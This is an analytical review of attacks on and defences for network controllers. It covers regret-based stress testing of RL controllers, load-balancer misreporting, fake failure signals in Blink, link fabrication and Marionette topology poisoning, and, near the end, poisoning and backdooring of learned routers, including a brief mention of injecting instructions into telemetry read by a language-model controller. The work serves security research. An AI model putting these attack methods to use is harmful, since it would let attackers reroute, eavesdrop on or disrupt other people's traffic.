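Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, present REGUARD, a system that searches directly for regret. They criticise several earlier tools for searching only for low reward, which often turns up outages that no policy could withstand. They tested three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, none of which chooses routes. Pensieve picks the quality of the next piece of a video stream. Sage controls congestion by deciding how fast a sender should transmit. Park balances load by assigning each incoming job to one of several servers.

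The search has two levels. The outer level is a reinforcement learner that builds a scenario step by step, for example by setting a link's bandwidth for each interval. Its reward is the regret it causes. The inner level estimates how well a good policy could have done in the same scenario. Finding the true best policy would take too long, so for Sage and Park the system runs several established hand-written methods under identical conditions and takes the best result. For Pensieve, it tries every possible sequence of choices over a short stretch of video. The operator can rule out unrealistic scenarios, for instance by capping packet loss or limiting how quickly capacity may change.

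This design gives a lower bound on the controller's worst regret. If the controller scores 40 and the best hand-written method scores 90, the regret is at least 50, because the best policy must score 90 or more. Hè and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the search can fall short:

$$R(\tilde e) \;\ge\; \max_{e} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^*)$$

The search returns the scenario $\tilde e$, and $e^*$ is the true worst case. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the outer search fell short of the best scenario it could have found, and $\delta(e^*)$ bounds how far the reference method falls short of the best policy in the worst case. The proof is conditional, and Hè and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ for any particular learning algorithm. A large gap therefore proves that the controller is weak, but the controller may still be unsafe if the gap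 is small.

| Controller | What it decides | Average gap on normal traffic | Largest average gap from another search | Average gap from REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Video quality | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.00 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) |
| Sage | Sending speed | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | Server for each job | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses as 43 to 64% across the three controllers, but the underlying measures differ. The ends of the range come from Park and Sage, and the detailed results for Pensieve are on a logarithmic scale. Park's figure is a gap in completion time that reached 204% in the worst case. A controller cannot lose more than 100% of its performance, so the gap must be extra time compared with the best hand-written method.

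The other searches help show which failures might happen by chance. For Sage, random changes in network conditions were enough to produce a gap of 40.7%, so a gap that large could plausibly arise without an attacker. Park's flaw was much harder to find. The next best search reached only 7.1%, so ordinary testing would probably miss a weakness that a determined attacker could find.

In one of Sage's failures, a link's bandwidth fell suddenly from 150 to 5 Mbit/s. Sage reasonably cut the number of packets it allowed in flight from 261 to 11, but then took 9.15 seconds to get back to half the original number. BBR, a conventional controller, also cut back sharply but regained half its earlier level in 0.05 seconds. An attacker who can fill a shared link with traffic and then stop could probably cause similar drops in the bandwidth left for others.

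### Jobs that wait while servers stand idle

Park is the closest of the three to a controller that handles requests for network capacity. Jobs arrive one at a time, and it must commit each one to a server without knowing what comes next. In the standard set-up, it receives eleven numbers: the estimated load on each of ten servers and the size of the new job. Its reward is higher when fewer jobs are unfinished at any moment. All the tests took place in a simulator.

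The search varied the timing and size of jobs, and found that Park did badly when short bursts of large jobs came before a stream of small ones. In one stretch of 107 decisions, Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers, including 86.5% to Server 1. A simple rule that picks the server expected to finish soonest sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast servers. For about three quarters of this stretch, at least one fast server was idle at every decision, and Park never chose one.

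The same pattern appeared across the difficult workloads, where Park sent 76.3% of jobs to Server 1, compared with 5.6% on normal workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions. An operator who watched only the total load would have seen plenty of spare capacity while jobs queued for the slowest machines.

Anyone allowed to submit jobs controls the timing and size of their own, so this kind of attack might need no special access. But the search controlled the entire stream of jobs, and one customer normally controls only a small part. Hè and colleagues do not measure how large a part an attacker would need. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because a later experiment in the same paper starts from an average gap of 33.5% for Park instead of 43.5%.

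Park also differs from admission control in that it cannot refuse a job. An admission controller with a similar flaw might reject customers while it had spare capacity, but the Park results don't show that any real controller would do so.

*A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) provides related evidence from a production system that assigns customers' virtual machines to servers. Trained models predict each machine's processor use, memory use and lifetime, and a hand-written rule uses these predictions to pack the machines onto servers. An analysis tool called SANJESH searched for harmful combinations of prediction errors and found cases with up to 4 times as much performance degradation as the operator's own evaluator had found. This figure isn't comparable with the factor of 6 for traffic engineering because it is relative to the operator's estimate,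 not the best possible placement. The result suggests that testing can miss serious failures even in a system that a large company runs every day.

### Traffic routers away from their training data

Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) say in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* that operators still make little use of deep learning for routing because it generalises poorly and is hard to interpret. They have an interest in this conclusion because they propose a rival method without a trained model. But their claim is consistent with the limits of DOTE's convergence proof, which holds only if future traffic resembles the training data.

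Conventional optimisers can also be sensitive to their inputs. Many operators express traffic engineering as a linear program, a problem in which the goal and all the limits are linear. The permitted routes form a solid with flat faces, and a best solution lies at one of its corners. A small change in demand can make a distant corner the best one, which changes the routes abruptly. Devraj and colleagues' system, Symphony, adds a quadratic penalty that smooths the problem, so that small changes in demand change the routes only slightly.

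Devraj and colleagues measured this sensitivity on a large commercial cloud network where several controllers each manage one part. For a quarter of site pairs, the controllers' estimates of demand in the same interval differed by more than 10%. The routes they computed could diverge by almost 80%, and the mismatch could overload links by 30%. A single controller would avoid this kind of overload, which comes from differences between controllers' estimates. Still, replacing a trained model with a solver does not remove the sensitivity to inputs.

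Better training can make a learned router less fragile. Liu and colleagues' router, FIGRET, works much like DOTE, but its training also penalises routes that send too much of the volatile traffic between two sites over one path. On two networks with bursty traffic, FIGRET had 41% and 53.9% fewer serious congestion events than DOTE.

FIGRET gives the most protection to pairs whose traffic has varied most in the past. This is a sensible defence against accidental bursts, but an attacker can choose a pair whose traffic has always been steady. In the triangle example, routes that protect only the traffic between B and C give an MLU of 1.25 if that traffic jumps to 4 units. If the traffic between A and B jumps instead, the MLU is 2.19, which is worse than the 2 that unprotected direct routes would give.

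Newer routers may generalise better. *LMTE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a pretrained language model to choose traffic splits. On recorded traffic from GÉANT, the router beat FIGRET by up to 14% when traffic changed abruptly and by up to 21% when traffic patterns drifted away from the training data. These gaps are far smaller than a factor of 6, but they compare two learned routers under chosen test conditions, without a search for the worst case.

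An operator could prepare for every possible traffic matrix by using demand-oblivious routing, but Perry and colleagues found that this performed fairly well on GÉANT and poorly on the other wide-area networks they tested. COPE, a compromise that optimises for expected traffic while limiting the worst case, did much better, but they concluded that it would not scale beyond networks with tens of nodes. *MATE* (2026) notes that stronger worst-case protection can make routing less efficient under normal traffic.

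### Changes that a real network could produce

Many attacks on neural networks make small changes to the input vector, the list of numbers given to a model. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, repeatedly calculates which way to change each number to make the model's output worse, takes a small step in that direction, and pulls the result back if it has moved too far from the original. The method suits images because an attacker can change one pixel without affecting the others. Network measurements depend on each other, so an attacker cannot change them independently.

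Sage, for example, reads 69 numbers about a connection. Hè and colleagues point out that projected gradient descent can raise the delivery rate and the packet loss together, until the inputs describe a fully used link with massive losses and no congestion. No real queue could produce these readings. The same problem arises in routing. If 12 Gbit/s enters the two-path network and the paths carry 6 Gbit/s each, the readings are 12, 6 and 6. Changing one reading to get 12, 9 and 6 would mean that the paths carry 3 Gbit/s more than enters the network.

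A model will produce an answer even for impossible telemetry readings, and a bad answer shows that the model is sensitive to them. But an attacker can't create such readings just by sending packets and would have to falsify the telemetry, which requires different access.

For an attacker who can only send traffic, the possible changes to a traffic matrix $D$ look like this:

$$D' = D + A, \qquad A_{s,t} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s,t} A_{s,t} \le B$$

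Here $A$ is the traffic the attacker adds and $B$ is the most its machines can send. $A_{s,t}$ is zero if the attacker has no machine that can send from entry point $s$. The attacker cannot directly remove other senders' traffic, although those senders often slow down when their packets are lost. These limits rule out many of the changes that a search over input vectors would consider. The remaining changes consist of real traffic, so the switches count it correctly and a check for inconsistent measurements finds nothing wrong.

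The attacker also has to account for the controller's reactions, because changing the routes changes the network's condition, and a traffic pattern that was harmful a few minutes earlier may no longer be. A realistic test therefore has to run the controller and the network together over time, as REGUARD does for its three controllers, instead of altering a single snapshot of the network.

### Flooding links to force new routes

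An attacker can do serious damage by sending traffic even when the controller contains no trained model. Gkounis, Kotronis and colleagues (2016), in *On the Interplay of Link-Flooding Attacks and Traffic Engineering*, studied an attack called Crossfire, which cuts off part of a network without sending any traffic to it. The attacker finds a link that carries traffic both to the target and to public servers nearby. A group of infected machines then fills the link with many small, ordinary-looking flows addressed to those servers, and the target loses its connection.

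Traffic engineering responds by moving traffic off the flooded link. The attacker then works out the new routes and floods another link. According to *A Novel Framework for Modeling and Mitigating Distributed Link Flooding Attacks* (2016), after each change the attacker can flood the extra links that the controller has brought into use, or move the flood closer to the target or farther away. Either way, the attacker repeatedly causes the controller to install new routes without having access to it.

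This persistence also helps to expose the attack. Each time the routes change, the target shares its flooded links with a different set of neighbours. Gkounis and colleagues calculate that any other node should be affected alongside the target in at most about half of the rounds, so after enough rounds the target stands out. A genuine crowd of users would not keep following one target from link to link, so investigators can use measurements from several rounds to distinguish a crowd from an attack, which they could not do with a single measurement.

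They tested the idea in simulations of real network layouts, using a conventional load balancer that improves routes by trial and selection. The defender identified the target in 99% of cases after about 12 rounds. It caught at least 95% of the infected machines when all of them took part in every round, but only about 10% when the attacker used a random tenth of them each time.

The rerouting was also disruptive, requiring roughly 55 to 59 rule changes per node. A method that tried to confine the changes to a small area needed only 11 to 13. It took about 14 rounds and identified the target in 95% of cases.

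A learned router would face the same cycle, and its blind spots could let an attacker cause each overload with less traffic. Suppose the two-path network is carrying 12 Gbit/s. With an even split, neither 10 Gbit/s path overloads until the total exceeds 20 Gbit/s, so an attacker must add more than 8 Gbit/s. If the attack traffic makes the router choose an 80/20 split, the first path is full once the total reaches 12.5 Gbit/s, so adding more than 0.5 Gbit/s overloads it. That is a sixteenth of the traffic needed with an even split. Gkounis and colleagues did not test a learned router, so this example only illustrates how much a blind spot could help an attacker.

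### Learned and conventional controllers under the same pressure

Learned controllers can hold up better than conventional ones under adversarial conditions. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, trained a reinforcement-learning adversary to reduce the performance of several congestion controllers by changing the available bandwidth, within limits on how abrupt the changes could be. Two learned controllers, Canopy and Orca, lost 7% and 12% of their bandwidth utilisation, while four conventional controllers lost between 17% and 30%.

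The adversary also distorted one of the controllers' measurements, the minimum round-trip time. With distortions of up to 50%, Canopy lost 3% and Orca lost 8%, while two conventional controllers lost 10% and 15%. Chen and colleagues say this test measures sensitivity and is not meant to represent a realistic attacker. The bandwidth test is more relevant to an attacker who can only send traffic, since competing traffic reduces the bandwidth available to others.

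Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the controllers follow changes in bandwidth. The learned controllers made larger adjustments, but these matched the available bandwidth more closely. The conventional ones followed rigid rules that an adversary could exploit. TCP LP, which lost the most, is designed to give way to other traffic at the first sign of congestion. The adversary kept triggering this response, so TCP LP left bandwidth unused.

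These results are compatible with Sage's 63.8% loss because the two papers tested different controllers and measured different things. Orca combines a trained model with a conventional method, and Canopy is trained with formal verification (mathematical checks on a model's behaviour) to make it more reliable. REGUARD also searches only for cases where a learned controller fails and a conventional one succeeds, and ignores the reverse. CCLab's adversary attacks each controller separately, which makes for a fairer comparison of the two types. A learned controller can therefore fail severely where a conventional one does not, yet hold up better under a different attack.

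Neither result applies directly to SDN routing. A congestion controller adjusts one sender's speed many times a second, so it can correct a mistake quickly. A routing controller may keep bad routes for several minutes, and those routes affect many senders at once. A comparable test for routing would give an adversary the same amount of traffic to use against a learned router and a conventional solver, then measure how much traffic each lost.

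The two papers also differ on whether training on difficult cases helps. Such training raised Orca's bandwidth utilisation under attack from 85.5% to 91.7%, with less than a 1% change on ordinary traffic. Retraining Sage on difficult scenarios recovered only part of the lost performance and, in the worst case, increased its gap on normal traffic about fifteenfold. Hè and colleagues therefore leave the trained model unchanged and add rules that correct its decisions while it runs.

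## False reports of load, failure and topology

A routing rule with no blind spots still installs bad routes if the data it works from are false. Suppose the two-path network is carrying its usual 12 Gbit/s when a report arrives that the second path's capacity has fallen from 10 Gbit/s to 1. The report is false, but the controller has no reason to doubt it. To minimise the maximum link utilisation (MLU), it makes the two paths equally full:

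$$\frac{x}{10} = \frac{12-x}{1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{120}{11} \approx 10.9$$

It therefore sends 10.9 Gbit/s down the first path, which can carry only 10 and drops the other 0.9 Gbit/s. The second path carries 1.1 Gbit/s and is 11% full.

The calculation is correct, so a more exact solver would produce the same bad split. On the reported figures, the network can carry 11 Gbit/s in total, so no split could deliver 12 and the controller's regret is zero. On the true figures, the best MLU is 0.6 and the controller gets 1.09, a regret of 0.49. An operator who judged the controller by its own telemetry would conclude that the network was too small and might buy more capacity.

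The only clue is that the counters on the second path show almost 1.1 Gbit/s passing without loss over a link with a reported capacity of 1 Gbit/s. To hide this, an attacker who falsifies the capacity would also have to falsify the counters at both ends of the link. Most defences against false reports look for a second measurement like this, which the attacker forgot to falsify or could not access.

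A false report can mislead a controller only if the controller uses that kind of data. DOTE takes traffic matrices as input, so false demand counts could mislead it but false loss figures could not. DRSIR learns from available bandwidth, delay and loss, so it is exposed to errors in all three. The attacks below all targeted systems that followed fixed, hand-written rules. The resulting damage shows how much false data can affect a known rule, but a trained policy might respond more or less strongly.

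### One compromised switch in ten

Many controllers spread new connections over a pool of equivalent servers or links. Each switch in the pool regularly reports its load, and the controller sends all new flows through the switch that reported the least until the next reports arrive. *Misreporting Attacks Against Load Balancers in Software-Defined Networking* (Burke, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has taken over one switch and under-reports its load to draw in traffic, which the attacker can then read or drop.

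Let $N$ be the number of switches in the pool and $M$ the fraction of its reports that the attacker falsifies. In an honest round, the switch has the same chance as any other of reporting the lowest load, $1/N$. In a false one, the attacker picks a figure from the lowest fraction $p$ of the loads the switch has seen before, and wins the round if the other $N-1$ switches all report more. The expected share of the pool's traffic is

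$$E = \frac{1-M}{N} + M(1-p)^{N-1}$$

Suppose the attacker controls one switch in a pool of ten and wants 30% of the traffic instead of the fair 10%. If every false report is a load of zero, $p$ is 0 and the equation becomes $0.3 = 0.1(1-M) + M$. The attacker has to falsify about 22% of the reports.

A string of zeros looks suspicious, so a careful attacker would report more plausible loads, but the attack quickly weakens as the reported loads rise. Drawing them from the lowest 1% of past loads raises the required fraction of false reports to 25%, and drawing them from the lowest 10% raises it to 70%. With the lowest 20%, even an attacker who falsified every report would expect to receive only 13% of the traffic. The attack therefore needs unusually low figures to succeed, which should make the false reports easier to detect.

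Burke and colleagues tested the attack on an emulated network run by Floodlight, an open-source SDN controller. Ten switches reported once a second, and each attack lasted five minutes. Reporting zero brought the attacker about 32% of the traffic when flows lasted about 1 second, close to the 30% target, and about 22% when they lasted about 25 seconds. Believable figures from the lowest 1% did nearly as well in both cases. Two of the four selection rules that Burke and colleagues tried averaged each report with earlier ones, but this made little difference. *Stealthy Misreporting Attacks Against Load Balancing* studies the same threat, and its attacker also learns the normal distribution of traffic before choosing the false figures.

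The shortfall with long flows probably comes from the honest rounds, because every report of zero load still won its round. A switch that has just taken on a batch of 25-second flows stays busy for many rounds, so it is unlikely to have the lowest load when it reports truthfully. If it won no honest rounds, its share would equal the fraction of reports the attacker falsified, which was 22 to 24%, almost the same as the measured share.

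The selection rule makes false reports unusually effective. All new flows in a round go to the switch that reports the lowest load, so a switch can gain all of them by understating its load by a tiny amount. A router that divides traffic in proportion to spare capacity would shift only a little traffic in response. The results therefore apply best to controllers that choose a single path or server, as DRSIR does, and less well to those that split traffic.

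### Why the detectors missed it

Burke and colleagues considered three existing detection systems and ruled out two of them, Sphinx and FlowMon, by argument, without running them. Sphinx compares each flow's counts from successive switches along its route, but the load reports give only totals for each port. Sphinx also cannot verify a switch at the edge of the network, where the pool sits. FlowMon compares what one end of a link sent with what the other end received, but the far end of each link to the pool is a server, which sends the controller no reports.

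They did try the two tests used by a third system, OpenWatch, which raises an alarm when a load, or the rise from one load to the next, is more than three standard deviations above its average. In an aggressive attack that falsified about 60% of reports and captured 55% of the traffic, the load test identified only 23% of the false rounds and the rise test only 2%. Both tests flag unusually high figures, so they are poorly suited to catching an attacker who reports low ones.

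The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution, did better. It compared the suspect switch's reports with those of the other switches and began to flag the attack within seconds. However, the threshold was a p-value of 0.05, which gives a false alarm in about one in twenty tests of an honest switch. With one-minute windows, that would be about 72 false alarms per switch per day, so the operator would need other evidence before taking a switch out of service.

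The upstream switch can provide a check on the load that a switch reports. In the test network, all flows entered through one gateway switch, whose counters record how much traffic it sent to each switch in the pool. If the gateway sent 30% of the traffic to a switch that reported almost none, the two reports would conflict. To hide the false report, an attacker would have to control the gateway too. Burke and colleagues suggest this check as an extension of FlowMon, though they did not build it, and CrossCheck applies the same principle to wide-area networks. The main drawback is the extra reporting, since collecting statistics too often or from too many switches overloads the system that collects them.

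Signed reports would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker controls the switch that holds the key. The upstream check works against both a dishonest switch and someone who rewrites an honest switch's reports in transit, if the attacker cannot also alter the gateway's report.

Over-reporting is harder to assess. A switch that exaggerates its load pushes traffic onto the other nine, and the attacker cannot easily observe how they share it. Burke and colleagues left that case for later work. Over-reporting may better suit an attacker who wants to cause congestion rather than eavesdrop.

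### Failures that never happened

An attacker can also create false evidence of a failure with ordinary packets, without taking over a switch. Meier and colleagues demonstrated this on Blink, which runs inside the switches and has no central controller or trained model. Blink detects failures by monitoring retransmissions. Senders retransmit packets that aren't acknowledged, so a sudden rise in retransmissions is a sign that the path has failed. For each block of destination addresses, Blink monitors a sample of 64 flows and moves the traffic to another path if half of them retransmit.

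The sample is small, and the attacker can gradually take it over. When a legitimate flow ends or pauses for two seconds, Blink gives its place to another flow, which may be one of the attacker's. The attacker's flows never pause, so they keep their places until Blink resets the whole sample, which it does every 8.5 minutes. Once these flows fill half the sample, the attacker can send repeats on all of them to make Blink treat a healthy path as failed.

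In the main example, 5.25% of the flows were malicious and a legitimate flow stayed in the sample for 8.37 seconds on average, a value taken from a recorded internet trace. Meier and colleagues report that the attacker needs 172 seconds on average to hold half the sample. In emulated runs with 2,000 legitimate and 105 malicious flows, it took about 200 seconds. The paper also prints a formula for the chance that a malicious flow holds a given place after time $t$:

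$$P(t) = 1-(1-q)^{\,t/t_R}$$

Here $q$ is the malicious fraction and $t_R$ is the average stay of a legitimate flow. With these values the formula reaches one half after about 108 seconds, so the 172-second figure presumably depends on something the formula omits. With any of these figures, the attacker has several minutes to spare before the reset.

Meier and colleagues consider 5% of the traffic to a popular destination substantial but within reach of a small botnet. The machines don't need to establish connections with the target network, since Blink only monitors passing packets. The experiment measured how quickly the attacker captured the sample, but not how much other users' traffic suffered after a reroute. That would depend on the alternative path, which might be merely slower, already full, or under the attacker's control.

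Meier and colleagues sketch, but do not test, a defence for Blink based on the timing of retransmissions. After a real failure, each sender waits before it retransmits, and the wait depends on its round-trip time, the time a packet takes to reach the destination and a reply takes to return. Retransmissions from many real flows should therefore follow a pattern that Blink could estimate beforehand from the round-trip times it observes. An attacker would need the round-trip times of other people's flows to imitate this pattern, and these are hard to obtain from an infected machine or a single link.

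An active probe is more direct. The switch sends a test packet along the suspect path and reroutes only if no answer comes back. This suits Blink badly, because Blink is meant to react at once and a probe takes at least one round trip. Meier and colleagues consider the defence burdensome for fast systems inside switches, but it may be practical in an SDN, because a few round trips are a negligible delay for a central controller that recomputes routes every five minutes.

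An interceptor, the attacker who sits on a link, can also attack probes. Meier and colleagues point out that an interceptor could drop or delay the probes of RON, an older system that reroutes traffic between cooperating machines when performance falls. DRSIR also uses probes to measure delay. An interceptor who held each probe for 50 milliseconds would make the link look 50 milliseconds slower, and any signature on the probe would remain valid because its contents had not changed. Comparing probe delays with the delays of ordinary traffic on the same link would expose an attacker who slows only the probes. If the attacker slows all traffic, the link really is slow, and the routing system should avoid it.

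### Links that do not exist

Loads and capacities are useful only if the controller has an accurate map of the network. To build the map, the controller sends a discovery packet to switch A and tells the switch to send it out of a particular port. Switch B receives the packet at the other end of the cable and, under a default rule, returns it to the controller with the number of the port where it arrived. The controller then records a link between the two ports. It repeats this for every port, at intervals of a tenth of a second to several seconds.

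The controller records where a discovery packet started and where it came back, but not what happened in between. Anyone who can carry such a packet from switch A to a distant switch C can therefore make the controller record a direct link from A to C. *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) introduced this link fabrication attack and another that misleads the controller about where a machine is connected. Such attacks are called topology poisoning, but they corrupt a running controller's map of the network and need not involve training data.

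Suppose an attacker adds a phantom third path of 10 Gbit/s to the two-path network. A controller that minimises the MLU sends 4 Gbit/s down each of the three paths and calculates an MLU of 0.4. If nothing carries the traffic sent down the phantom path, a third of the total is lost. If the attacker instead relays it over the first real path, that path carries 8 Gbit/s and the MLU is 0.8. No traffic is lost, but the attacker can read a third of the total.

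The first defences, TopoGuard and its successor TopoGuard+, look for signs that an ordinary machine is handling discovery packets. A fabricated link also tends to be slower than a real one, because relaying a packet takes time. Smyth, McSweeney and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting link fabrication attacks in software-defined networks*, proposed a vetting period for each new link, during which the controller compares the link's latency with that of known good links.

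Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues showed in *Link Latency Attack in Software-Defined Networks* (2021) that an attacker can get past both TopoGuard systems using only compromised machines at the edge of the network, without compromising a switch. As a countermeasure, they trained a model to recognise fabricated links, and it was 98.22% accurate on an emulated network. In *Real-time Link Verification in Software-Defined Networks* (2023), Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues report that the attack can cause outages. They add a second detector for networks whose layout changes often, which retrains itself on latencies captured from live traffic.

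The later results suggest caution about the 98% figure. The 2023 experiments used attack rates of 3 to 7%, and at 3%, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 97% accurate. The new detector had a false-positive rate below 0.2% and an F1 score of 70%, which combines how many attacks it catches with how many of its alarms are correct. If the attack rate is the share of fabricated links in the data, these figures imply that it caught only a little over half of them. An operator could act on its alarms, since most would be correct, but the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that a link was genuine.

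### Marionette

Latency checks and edge monitoring both rely on the assumption that the control plane is trustworthy. Chen, La Porta and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning*, present an attack called Marionette that breaks this assumption. The attacker has compromised either an application that runs on the controller or one member of a cluster of controllers, and has ordinary permission to install flow rules. The leading controller is not compromised, but it receives a false map of the network.

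Suppose switch C lies between A and B. The attacker installs a rule on C that overrides the default one and forwards A's discovery packets to B, which returns them to the controller. The controller then records a direct link from A to B, with C missing from that path. When it later routes traffic from A to B, it installs no rule on C, so the packets would stop there. The attacker adds rules on C to forward them. Customers notice nothing, but the traffic passes through C while the controller's map shows it going directly from A to B.

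The false map has to look plausible, so Marionette changes only a few links and keeps exactly one on each port, which means a check for ports with two neighbours finds nothing. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose which links to change. The learner rewires pairs of links on a copy of the map. It earns a reward of 1 when enough traffic would pass through the chosen switch and the map still resembles the original, and −1 otherwise. On a layered data-centre layout of 36 switches and 48 links, it found a false map that was 92% the same as the real one, with about four links altered. That map brought more than 60% additional flows to the eavesdropping point. The attacker's policy was the only trained one in the experiment, and the victims computed ordinary shortest paths.

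Chen and colleagues carried out the attack on five open-source controllers. They also examined 13 discovery protocols, of which nine were fully vulnerable and one partly. The other three do not rely on the OpenFlow mechanism that Marionette exploits. In clusters of two of the controllers, ONOS and OpenDaylight, even a standby member with no connection to the switches could carry out the attack by writing the rules into the cluster's shared database. The leader then installed them without checking where they came from.

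Existing defences miss this attack. Authentication accepts the discovery packets because they are genuine and unaltered. Sphinx and a probing system called SPV trust the control plane, where the attack begins. Programs that look for conflicts between flow rules check the rules that carry users' traffic but not the default rules that return discovery packets. An obvious fix would be to stop ordinary applications and standby controllers from overriding those default rules, but Chen and colleagues found no such access control in any of the five controllers.

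### Randomised link discovery

In September 2026, largely the same team proposed a broader defence in *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). They trace the known attacks to a single weakness, that discovery packets are easy to recognise. The packets carry a fixed type and name their own source because the format comes from traditional networks, where each switch has to identify itself to its neighbours. A central controller both sends and receives the packets, so it can keep a private table of which packet it sent to which port. It can then fill the packets with random values, which leaves the attacker's rules nothing fixed to match.

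The protocol, ChameleonDisc, uses three kinds of probe. The controller sends a decoy that looks like a traditional discovery packet, alongside a randomised packet on the same port. If either indicates that a link has changed, the controller sends a camouflaged probe that resembles the ordinary traffic of a newly connected machine, and accepts the change only if this probe confirms it. In a Marionette attack, the attacker's rule forwards the decoy so that it indicates the false link, while the other two probes return the real one. The disagreement reveals the attack and helps the controller work out which switch to inspect.

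An attacker could try to guess the random values. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can hide at most 100 rules in a switch and that each rule matches one of 65,260 available packet types. The chance of catching a given packet is then $P = 100/65{,}260$, or about 0.15%. The controller wants three consistent results in a row before it takes a change further, and the expected number of rounds before the attacker manages this is

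$$\frac{1}{P^3}+\frac{1}{P^2}+\frac{1}{P} \approx 278 \text{ million}$$

At one round every five seconds, that is about 44 years. The calculation covers only attackers who install rules. A compromised switch can relay every unfamiliar packet without guessing, and the camouflaged probe is meant to detect this.

The paper compares how several defences perform against five ways of creating a false link:

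| How the attacker creates the false link | Authenticated packets | Latency check | Sphinx | SPV | ChameleonDisc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine forges a discovery packet | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Switch forges the message to the controller | Fails | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Machine replays an old packet | Only if the secret changes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
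| Switch relays packets | Fails | Fails | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Flow rules redirect packets (Marionette) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Stops it |

The designers of the system in the last column made this comparison, and some entries make older defences look stronger than they are. For instance, the Link Latency Attack evades TopoGuard+ but is not among the five attacks compared.

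On an emulated network of 252 links, the controller took a median of 4.06 seconds to detect a switch that relayed packets and settle on the correct topology map. The extra processor load was 13.0 percentage points of one core in one experiment and 2.6 in another on the same network. On a network of 816 links, the median detection time was 4.3 seconds when probing every 3 seconds, and 11.8 seconds, with less load, when probing every 15 seconds.

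Verification also delays true reports. When a real link failed, the switch reported it to the controller within a median of 0.01 seconds, but the controller waited 4.53 seconds before accepting the change, to make sure that no probe came back. If a failed link was carrying 6 Gbit/s and nothing else rerouted the traffic, about 27 gigabits would be lost during the wait. The delay is a serious problem for a network that relies on the controller for fast recovery, but a minor one where switches hold backup paths and the controller only rebalances the load every few minutes.

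The guarantee depends on the attacker wanting to stay hidden. Chen and colleagues assume that such an attacker leaves ordinary traffic alone, because interfering with it would disrupt the network and attract attention, but an attacker who wants to cause an outage has no such reason to avoid disruption. The design also requires a trustworthy leading controller and a network made up entirely of OpenFlow switches. It protects only the topology map, so a switch that handles every probe correctly can still under-report its load.

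### When the controller learns

Fixed rules made these attacks easy to plan. Burke and colleagues could calculate in advance how many false reports they needed because the system always selects the option with the lowest figure. Blink's threshold is always half the sample, and Marionette could predict which routes the victim would choose on the false map. A learned policy has no such fixed rule, so an attacker needs a copy of the model or a surrogate to make the same calculations.

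This protection may be weak, because an attacker who can see the results doesn't need to predict them. A compromised switch can count the traffic it receives, and Burke and colleagues note that the attacker can falsify more reports until the switch receives the desired share. The same trial and error should work on a trained policy if its response is reasonably steady. It would work less well where the attacker cannot observe the outcome, as when the aim is to overload a distant link.

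Neural networks are also harder to defend because their behaviour is hard to predict. With the MLU rule, an engineer can work out on paper that a false capacity of 1 Gbit/s produces a split of 10.9 and 1.1 Gbit/s. A neural network that was not trained on such a capacity might barely change the split, or might send all 12 Gbit/s down the first path. The engineer has to test it, and there are far more combinations of false readings than anyone can test. If the controller uses a language model, an attacker can also target it by writing instructions in the telemetry's text.

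Many learned routers also use past data, which can prolong the effect of a false report. DOTE takes the twelve most recent traffic matrices as input. If a new matrix arrives every five minutes, DOTE uses a false one for an hour, whereas a solver that used only the latest matrix would use it for five minutes. However, the other eleven matrices may dilute the false one. Which effect is stronger depends on the learned weights.

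A router that keeps learning while it runs can stay misled even longer. Suppose a router updates its cost estimate only for the path it has just used, moving the estimate halfway towards each new measurement. Path A has a true cost of 1 and path B has a true cost of 1.5, so the router uses A. One false measurement of 9 raises the estimate for A to 5. The router switches to B, stops measuring A, and stays on B after the false reports end. If it occasionally tries A at random, it needs four accurate measurements to lower the estimate below B's 1.5, moving it to 3, 2, 1.5 and then 1.25. The load balancers that Burke and colleagues attacked would have recovered within a few accurate reports, because they could receive reports from a switch without choosing it.

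Learning does not always make a controller more sensitive to false data. In the CCLab experiments, two learned congestion controllers lost less performance than two conventional ones when an adversary distorted one of their measurements. None of the four controllers chose routes, but the result suggests that a policy that uses several signals can partly compensate when one is wrong.

The defences in this section all act on data before a policy reads it, so they apply to learned routers as well as fixed rules. If a router learns as it runs and upstream counters contradict a switch's report, the controller can keep the current routes, send a probe, and delay the learning update until the figures agree. This check adds seconds to a loop that runs every few minutes, and the router won't need accurate measurements later to undo the effect of any false figures the check keeps out of the update.

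## Poisoned training data and altered models

If false data pass such a check, a learning router trains on them, and the resulting weights keep affecting routes after the attacker has left. Anyone who can edit the weights directly can change routes without false data.

### Ways into a model

Recorded traffic is the easiest part of the training process to reach, because anyone who sends packets during recording adds to the data. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), the attacker supplies traffic from a single device. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), the attacker adds a few crafted flows but cannot change the labels that identify each flow's type. Both papers study models that classify traffic rather than route it.

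The security of a router trained in a simulator depends on whoever wrote the simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes backdoors that an attacker can plant through a malicious simulator without altering the rewards. Other routers, such as DRSIR, learn from rewards measured on a real network, so false loss or delay figures corrupt their training directly. Jamming can do the same to an admission model. If a router keeps learning after deployment, each new round of telemetry gives an attacker another opportunity to corrupt its training.

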